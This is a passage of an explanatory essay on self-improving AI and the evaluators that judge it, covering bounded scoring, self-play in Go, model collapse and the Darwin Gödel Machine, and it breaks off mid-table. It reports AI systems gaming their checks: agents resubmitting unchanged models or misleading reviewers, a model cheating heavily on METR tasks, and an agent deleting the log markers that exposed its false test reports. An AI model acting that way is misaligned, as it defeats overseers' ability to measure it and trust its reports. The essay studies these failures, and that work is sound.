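Nobody would write the candidate q for any other purpose, either. The more realistic danger is that a proposer learns to predict the evaluator from its verdicts or comments, and then makes candidates that the evaluator will approve. The theorem does not apply to human reviewers, since they are not programs that always finish, but this does not show that they judge better.

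### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues show that both guarantees hold again if the evaluator considers a fixed number of candidates, gives each a fixed number of steps, and counts only what the candidate does within those steps. The evaluator can then run every candidate and pick one that beats the current program, if there is one. The trick with q fails because q would have to run the whole evaluator within its own step limit, and the evaluator takes longer than that.

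But the guarantees now apply to the bounded score, and this can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program has six tasks, and the evaluator counts only right answers that arrive in time. The true score counts late ones too:

| Version | Right and in time | Right but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
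| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator accepts every update, yet the last version solves only half of what the first one did. No version cheats or contains a copy of the evaluator. Moser and colleagues designed the sequence by hand, so it shows that such drift can happen but not how often. Real loops have the same weakness. The five-minute training runs in Karpathy's *autoresearch* reward an edit that speeds up early learning, even if it would make a longer run worse.

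Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a larger budget. An outside check of this sort helped A-Evolve-Training, an automated system described in Chen and colleagues' survey. The system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human help. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new records while its result on an outside target didn't move. The system detected this and began to count such records against a candidate. It could do so only because its own changes had not distorted the outside score.

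### From proof checkers to judges of research

The same survey ranks evaluators by how far one can trust them:

| Evaluator | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and type checkers | never accept an invalid step |
| Tests, benchmarks and running code | right about the cases they cover, silent about the rest |
| Reward models and AI judges | limited by the judge's competence, and open to exploitation |
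| A model's confidence in its own answer | the cheapest signal and the easiest to fool |

From top to bottom, the evaluators become less reliable but can handle a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that systems have improved themselves most where their evaluators were most reliable, though they call this a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. An AI judge agrees with people about 80 percent of the time on which of two answers is better, but it tends to favor longer answers, answers in a certain position and its own answers.

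In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 automated improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how easily one can check results. Checking relies on tests or exact answers in the first rank, simulation in the second, reproduction of published results in the third, laboratory instruments in the fourth, and expert judgment without a known right answer in the fifth. Fifty-three of the 55 loops were in the first three ranks.

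Models' weaker knowledge of the other fields does not fully explain this. Among the 17 fields with suitable data, the number of loops was still strongly related to ease of checking after Tan and colleagues controlled for the models' knowledge (a partial correlation of −0.67). The relation to knowledge, after controlling for ease of checking, was weaker and could have been chance. In economics, history and philosophy, for instance, models did well on knowledge tests, but nobody had built a loop. Researchers tend to start where checking is easy, so the count is a better guide to where loops exist than to where they could work.

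Research is among the hardest things to judge. In a test cited by the survey, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and consistently overrated their soundness. In another study, AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers rated the best AI agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviews that also covered the code and data were less favorable.

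Human reviewers are not very consistent either. The conference NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

### OpenAI's manuscripts with and without Lean

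OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics, which included several of the Erdős solutions, contains results at two levels of this ranking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, readers have to rely on OpenAI's selection and their own judgment.

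The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Formalization prevents sign errors like this one, because Lean would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but experts had had only a day to check the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unformalized proofs, which are the majority, contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

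When most of a model's proofs are wrong, even a reviewer who rarely accepts a wrong proof can let many through. Suppose a model finds correct proofs for 400 of 4,000 problems and writes convincing but wrong ones for the rest. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the correct proofs and 5 percent of the wrong ones lets through 360 correct and 180 wrong, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. Lean would accept none of the wrong ones. OpenAI's real error rate may be far lower than a third, but nobody can know it until people have checked the proofs.

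OpenAI's August release was smaller and easier to trust. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company took responsibility for the correctness of all ten results. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, or whether the result is new or important. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected the model had generated them itself. If so, the model was also selecting what to prove. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders see where it fails.

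### Benchmarks as judges of alignment research

In some research, benchmarks can be used to evaluate results quickly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results.

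The researchers made the score hard to exploit. For each problem, a separate evaluator took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80 percent of the distance to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was entirely hidden from them. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

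On all ten problems, the top method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to test conversations of one to five turns with an automated auditor. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This is good evidence that a varied set of tests can keep a proxy useful under a fair amount of search, at least for behavior that people already know how to measure.

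The comparison with people is weaker. After an average of 6.4 hours, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which researchers had submitted one. But the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of two points, the highest score would still be more than five points above average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

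They also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others tried to imitate the benchmarks or to mislead the reviewer about their plans. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem. However, the agents ran on Opus 4.8, which also reviewed the suspected cheating, so it could have missed tricks that it would not recognize as cheating.

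In an early test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent. This result is less convincing than the ones with hidden tests because Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit that measured its success.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no such tests. Without them, automated alignment work could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

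### The original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model, Opus 4.8, on the open questions behind two unpublished papers. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model like TabPFN receives data unlike its training data. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

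The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with very little help, but their research judgment was poor. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings, although neither agent had used half of its budget. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were quick to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

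The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

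Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could train models on those judgments and perhaps make quick progress. But both papers the AI reviewers judged were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them. Testing this idea would require giving the reviewers good papers too.

Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave similar results. The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but these biases are unlikely to explain scores this low. The contrast with the alignment agents doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator, because those agents also had much narrower tasks and could try well over a hundred methods.

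### One model, three time horizons

Even with automatic scoring, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

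Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. R&D World reports how much the estimate depended on that choice:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The middle estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the runs with cheating removed the data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

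Only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few disputed runs can change the estimate enormously. METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far above the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. The standard rule is sensible, but the 11.3-hour estimate measures only what Sol did within the rules. Sol may have been able to honestly complete some of the tasks on which it cheated, but those runs provide little evidence either way.

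## When a learner can train on data it makes itself

The rules of Go determine who won, so a program that knows them can play against itself, score every game exactly, and make as much training data as its computers allow. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, without any human games, and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". If every subject worked like Go, an unrestricted learner would need no outside data.

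### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network reads the board and outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of who will win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first.
2. Before each move, a tree search explores 1,600 lines of play and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. It visits promising moves most often, and each move's share of the visits becomes an improved probability π.
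3. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, and later games use the new network.

At each point in step 2, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of the forecasts made so far after that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of those visits that continued with that move, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, an untried move with P = 0.1 gets a bonus of 1. If the move has had nine visits, the bonus is only 0.1, so Q matters more.

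The loop works because the search plays much better than the network alone. After 40 days of training, the network had a rating of 3,055 by itself and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. By imitating the search, the network gains some of its strength, and the next search starts from a better network. Imitation also gets around Turing's limit on learning from reward, because π gives the network a target for every move, while the result of a game carries at most one bit.

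AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning all 100 games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at playing, so imitating people would have held the program back.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The program, *AlphaZero*, trained a separate network for each game. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of 100 games against it. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialized processors were generating games. During play, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's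 70 million, so its network must have been far better at choosing which positions to examine.

### What people supplied

Both papers list the knowledge of the game that the programs received:

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, including legal moves and final score | yes | yes |
| Network laid out like the board | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | yes | no |
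| Search settings tuned for the game | yes | almost none |

The rules of the game let the search try any move and compute exactly what position follows, and they determine who won. The program therefore has a perfect simulator and a perfect evaluator. Few problems outside games and mathematics come with either.

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's learning as *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) disputes this. It treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, together with experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had tree search, convolutions, the board and the rules built in.

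Marcus's best evidence is DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games. It received the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules, tree search or altered copies of the data. Marcus guessed that DeepMind had tried this system on Go, seen it fail, and not reported the failure. If the Atari system couldn't have mastered Go, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its extra structure, whether or not anyone ran the test.

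Later systems showed that some of the structure was unnecessary. AlphaZero didn't use the board's symmetries and still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind's MuZero went further by learning the rules during self-play and searching with its own model of them, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains. But MuZero kept tree search, the part Marcus considered most important, and the real game still determined who won. *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security* (2022) adds that MuZero doesn't generalize from one game to another.

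*Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023) defends a version of empiricism that accepts built-in machinery for learning, as long as it is general, rather than requiring a completely blank slate. Tree search arguably qualifies, since it works for several games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to show that a game program can be both general and strong.

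Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, but people gave it almost no knowledge of good play. Starting from the rules of Go, which fit on a page, the program learned corner sequences that professionals use, as well as new ones that it later played more often. People's valuable contribution was an exact way to test any idea about Go.

### Exploits that self-play missed

Exact scoring helps a program only with the games it plays. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position.

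The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained with. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after 0.13 percent as much training. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained another adversary. This one lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones:

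| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| none, with the passing rule | 100% |
| 4,096 positions, with the passing rule | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions, without the passing rule | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary trained to beat it loses to amateurs. The adversary's strategy is simple enough for human experts to learn, and they have used it to beat several superhuman programs. Training KataGo further against the adversary did not remove the weakness. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defense, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

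The likely explanation is that strong players seldom build such rings, so self-play rarely produced the positions that would have exposed the mistake. In theory, an idealized form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor and was still far from such a strategy.

A learner that judges its progress by playing itself can therefore score every game correctly and still fail to detect a serious weakness. This doesn't show that it needs human data, because the adversary also learned from computer-generated games. But it does need opponents that search for its mistakes, and it may have to keep making new opponents.

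### Model collapse

There is no set of rules for scoring an ordinary sentence. If a language model simply trains on its own text, each new model learns the chance features of the text sampled from the previous one.

Suppose a language has 100 equally common words. A model learns how often each word occurs from a text of 100 words drawn at random, then generates another 100 words to train the next model. On average, only 63 of the language's words appear in the first text. The model gives the missing words a probability of zero, so no later model can bring them back. About 47 words remain in the second text and about 16 in the tenth. Eventually, by chance alone, every text repeats a single word.

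Larger samples greatly slow this loss. With 10,000 words per text, ten rounds would almost certainly lose none of the hundred. But real language has so many rare words, facts and constructions that even a huge sample misses some.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found this effect in several kinds of model, including a small language model that they repeatedly retrained on the previous version's output. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different colored tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

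Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so the main experiment was rather artificial. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. For linear regression, the simplest case, the part of the error caused by noise grows as follows, relative to the first model:

- n after n rounds, if each round replaces the data
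- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if each round adds to the data

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times as large if the learner discards the old data and at most 1.55 times as large if it keeps it. With the old data kept, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size, however many rounds follow. Experiments with language models and image models showed the same contrast. Keeping the old data prevents the decline, but the later models are still no better than the first.

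To do better, the learner needs a way to select from its output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that filtering generated data with a verifier prevents collapse even if the verifier makes mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi et al., 2025) analyzed the longer run and found that filtering helps at first but gradually pulls the model toward whatever the verifier accepts as correct. Unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and may reverse.

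Training on its own answers can narrow what a model learns, even when a perfect verifier checks them. Suppose a model tries three problems 100 times each and solves the first 90 times, the second 10 times and the third never. If it trains on all its correct answers, 90 percent of them come from the problem it already solves reliably, and none come from the third. Choosing problems of the right difficulty therefore matters as well as checking the answers.

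### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), one model both writes problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short Python program, its input and its output. The model sees two of the three and must supply the third. When the program is missing, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code checks the answer. The model's reward for writing a problem is 1 minus its average success rate at solving it, or zero if it never succeeds, so the reward is highest for problems that are hard but possible.

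A version with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.0 on programming tests. Larger models gained more. The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose Python and the three types of problem.

An interpreter cannot check answers to mathematics questions written in plain English. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. With no interpreter to check the answers, the method treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers match that answer, and a penalty discourages repeated questions. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had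 gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests.

Training on a majority vote reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 50 percent of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins nearly every vote, so training teaches the Solver to always give it. Checking answers by running code would reward the right answer instead. If the Solver gives the right answer 60 percent of the time, both methods reward it, and the vote does so without an external check.

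R-Zero makes this worse, because its Challenger gets the most reward for questions where the vote is close, and close votes are the least reliable. As the questions got harder over the three rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025), training on majority votes at first improved a model about as much as training on the true answers. With longer training, the model learned to give wrong answers consistently, and its performance collapsed.

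Many newer systems follow one of these two approaches:

- *SPADE* (2026) belongs to the first group, since the model practices in artificial environments that run as programs. It also describes Self-Questioning Language Models, which belong to the second. One model writes and solves problems on a given topic, and the writer earns a reward for problems that the vote shows are neither always solved nor always missed.
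- *R-Diverse* (2026) builds on R-Zero and tackles what it calls a "diversity illusion". R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so a Challenger can avoid it by asking for the same calculation in different words.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) to questions about long texts, which the model in training also writes.
- *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

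The last two extend to areas where exact checks are hardest to find. A learned judge that shares the solver's mistakes will reward those mistakes, just as a majority vote does.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts without a pretrained model. One part of the system searches all the programs a universal machine can run for ones whose output is useful training data, and the other part learns to predict that output. Neither part trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions on several natural datasets improve steadily as the researchers add computing power. It also learns to pick up patterns from examples in its input. This is good evidence that computation alone can provide some useful inductive bias. But the method may never match a model trained on human text, because that text contains facts about the world that no amount of computation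 would reveal.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These gains could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts.

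A made-up example shows how this can happen. The base model has a 5 percent chance per attempt on 80 percent of the problems. After training, the model has a 50 percent chance on 60 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 28 | 61% | 60% |
| 128 | 80% | 60% |

Training made this model far more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly improve abilities the base model already has, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions can add new ones.

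*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) further supports the sharpening view. Training a Qwen model with correct rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 29.1 points. Rewards based on majority votes raised it by 27.1 points, and random rewards by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from drawing out something the model already had. Random rewards largely failed to help other model families. Absolute Zero and R-Zero also report most of their results on Qwen models, so part of their gains may have the same explanation.

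Others dispute the conclusion. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that with hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model still did better than the base model, however many attempts they allowed. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than usual. It learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

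The cleanest experiment may be *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025), because it controls what the model knew beforehand. The researchers taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Supervised training on worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. In this experiment, reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills it already had.

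The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability, so in a sense it can already play a perfect game. But with about 250 options per move, it would choose a particular sequence of 100 moves about once in 10^240 games, and nobody would say that training merely sharpened an ability AlphaGo Zero already had. For a learner with limited compute, raising the chance of a solution from one in a trillion to one in ten is in practice a new ability. Yue and colleagues' results show that current training often makes smaller changes than that and sometimes loses rare solutions.

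### Zenil's argument for model synthesis

Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that no language model can improve indefinitely by training on its own output. In his setup, a share α of each round's training data is fresh real data, and the current model generates the rest. If the new model could fit this mixture perfectly, the original error would be multiplied by 1 − α every round. At α = 0.1, 22 rounds would remove about 90 percent of it, so in the ideal case a steady supply of real data is enough to keep reducing the error.

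Zenil assumes, however, that a truly self-improving system must become independent of outside data, so α falls toward zero. From this he derives that the model loses diversity, as in the example with 100 words, and that its average output drifts at random because nothing corrects it. Using several models only delays these failures, since the errors they share remain uncorrected.

The drift depends on the random error staying equally large in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' second process keeps the older generated data, which Zenil's model leaves out. The share of real data also falls toward zero in this process, but the total amount of data grows, so each round adds a smaller error and the sum of the errors stays small. A falling share of real data is therefore not enough to cause collapse.

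Zenil also appeals to the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data can't add information about the data's source. This limits what a learner can find out about the world, but it doesn't limit how much a learner can gain by computing. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero gained no information about Go in this sense, yet it went from random play to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo.

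He accepts AlphaZero as an exception because its rules provide a perfect verifier. In open-ended subjects, he argues, a learned verifier would collapse like the model, and a simple fixed one would invite reward hacking. This is too strong, because a verifier that people train on real judgments and then freeze can't collapse, though a model can still exploit its mistakes. The filtering experiments also show that an imperfect verifier can help for some time. R-Zero's decline in label quality and Yi and colleagues' analysis fit a weaker claim, that a learner can't keep improving for long beyond what its verifier can judge.

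Zenil's remedy is *model synthesis*, in which the learner searches for short programs that could have generated the data and tests them by intervening, instead of only imitating the data's statistics. His Coding Theorem Method runs many small Turing machines and treats an output as simple if many of them produce it. By the usual count, there are about 27 trillion such machines with two symbols and five states, and roughly 3,600 times as many with six. The method therefore needs exponentially more computation as programs get longer, as Levin search does, and Zenil handles larger objects by cutting them into small blocks. His argument that the symbolic step brings a model closer to the truth also assumes that the true mechanism is one of the short programs.

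A revised version of the paper makes the more modest claim that the usual training objective doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn to search for programs, though it accepts that one could. It also reports an experiment in which context tree weighting, the prediction method from the AIXI approximation, predicted the next bit better than a Transformer but was no better at extrapolating or at recovering the exact mechanism. So good prediction alone is weak evidence that a learner has found the right program.

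Language models can already do part of what Zenil asks for. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes programs and Python runs them, and AlphaEvolve does the same on a larger scale. Neither enumerates small machines, because a network trained on human code proposes much better programs. Zenil makes a good case for testing a learner's ideas independently, but not for his way of generating them.

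## What happens when a learner changes how it learns

AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without changing the learning rule its designers had written. A learner that rewrites its own learning rule needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict test as part of his design for the *Gödel machine*, which may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, meaning its expected total future reward.

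### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share the computer's time. One works on the task, and the other searches for proofs. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the utility function and whatever is known about the environment. The proof searcher works through the consequences of these axioms, looking for a theorem of the form

E[U | switch to q now] > E[U | keep running p]

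where p is the current code, q is a rewritten version and U is the total future utility. When it finds such a theorem, the machine switches to q.

Running p includes searching for something better than q, so the theorem also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The theorem also accounts for every later rewrite that q would make, so the machine needs no separate theorem about getting better at improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as all higher levels collapsing into one.

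The proof must use the current utility function. A rewrite that merely made the scoring more generous would fail, because it wouldn't raise utility as the machine now defines it. EURISKO, whose heuristics could edit the code that rated them, had no such protection. (A proof doesn't help if the utility function was a poor proxy from the start.)

Some useful rewrites have short proofs. A textbook argument shows that merge sort returns the same list as insertion sort and needs fewer comparisons on long lists. But insertion sort may be faster if people mostly send very short lists, so the axioms must also describe what people will send.

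Whether a rewrite of a modern AI system improves it usually depends on facts that nobody can write down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help one language model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained. A developer could find out whether it helps by running the agent with the tool for an afternoon, but could not prove it from general principles.

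Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. If a proof has 40 steps and the searcher has ten options at each step, there are 10^40 candidates, and the machine stays unchanged until it finds the right one. Some real improvements have no proof, as Moser and colleagues' theorem about evaluators implies.

A further difficulty arises when the successor also acts on proofs. The easiest argument for trusting it would be that anything it proves from the same axioms is true, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms can't establish this about itself in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. The machine can still make rewrites whose benefits it can prove directly, but it can't rely on the easy argument for trusting a successor.

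*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible implementation existed until language-model agents arrived. Those agents became feasible because they dropped the requirement for a proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. In their system, a coding agent improves itself by editing the software that gives its language model tools and instructions, while the model's weights never change. Because this editing is itself a coding task, they assumed that an agent that got better at coding would also get better at improving itself.

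The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple agent with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's logs from the benchmark go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
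3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

As a simplified example of the first step, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40 percent and has three children then gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30 percent and has none gets 0.30. The search therefore keeps building on weaker agents too, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

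After 80 new agents had been generated, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python software, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents' new features included better editing tools, ways to manage long histories and a step in which the agent reviews proposed solutions.

Luck in picking the best of 80 can't explain most of the SWE-bench gain. If every agent had been no better than the first and had faced 200 tasks, the top score would have been about 27 percent. Exposure to SWE-bench problems in training doesn't explain the gain either, because the first agent used the same model, which had probably seen some of them. The parents were able to study their own benchmark logs, which could have led to features that suit only those tasks, but Zhang and colleagues report that the features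 also helped with other models and benchmarks.

Two ablations tested the main ideas. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so better agents never helped make their successors. The other had no archive, so each version built on the latest one. The full system beat both. The first ablation suggests that letting the improver change helped, though it doesn't compare an early and a late agent on the same task.

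How well the agents implemented the features mattered more than the features themselves. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reports that two of the agents tried to add finer control over editing, and one scored 23.3 percent while the other scored 40.5 percent.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or roughly $275 for each new agent. The system could rewrite the agent that makes changes, but people had set the model, the benchmarks, and the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive, and the system could not change those.

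*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes a case of cheating. Language models sometimes produce false reports of having run tests, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. They detected the false reports with markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and so received a high score without solving the problem. The researchers caught it because they had kept a record of every change.

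### An agent's score and its descendants

Researchers at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, found in 2025 that a coding agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so a better coder is not necessarily a better improver. They built the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which selects agents by their descendants' performance instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with everything descended from it.

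A made-up example shows why this matters:

| Agent | Own score | Descendants' scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 41%, 40%, 42% |
| B | 34% | 38%, 47%, 55% |

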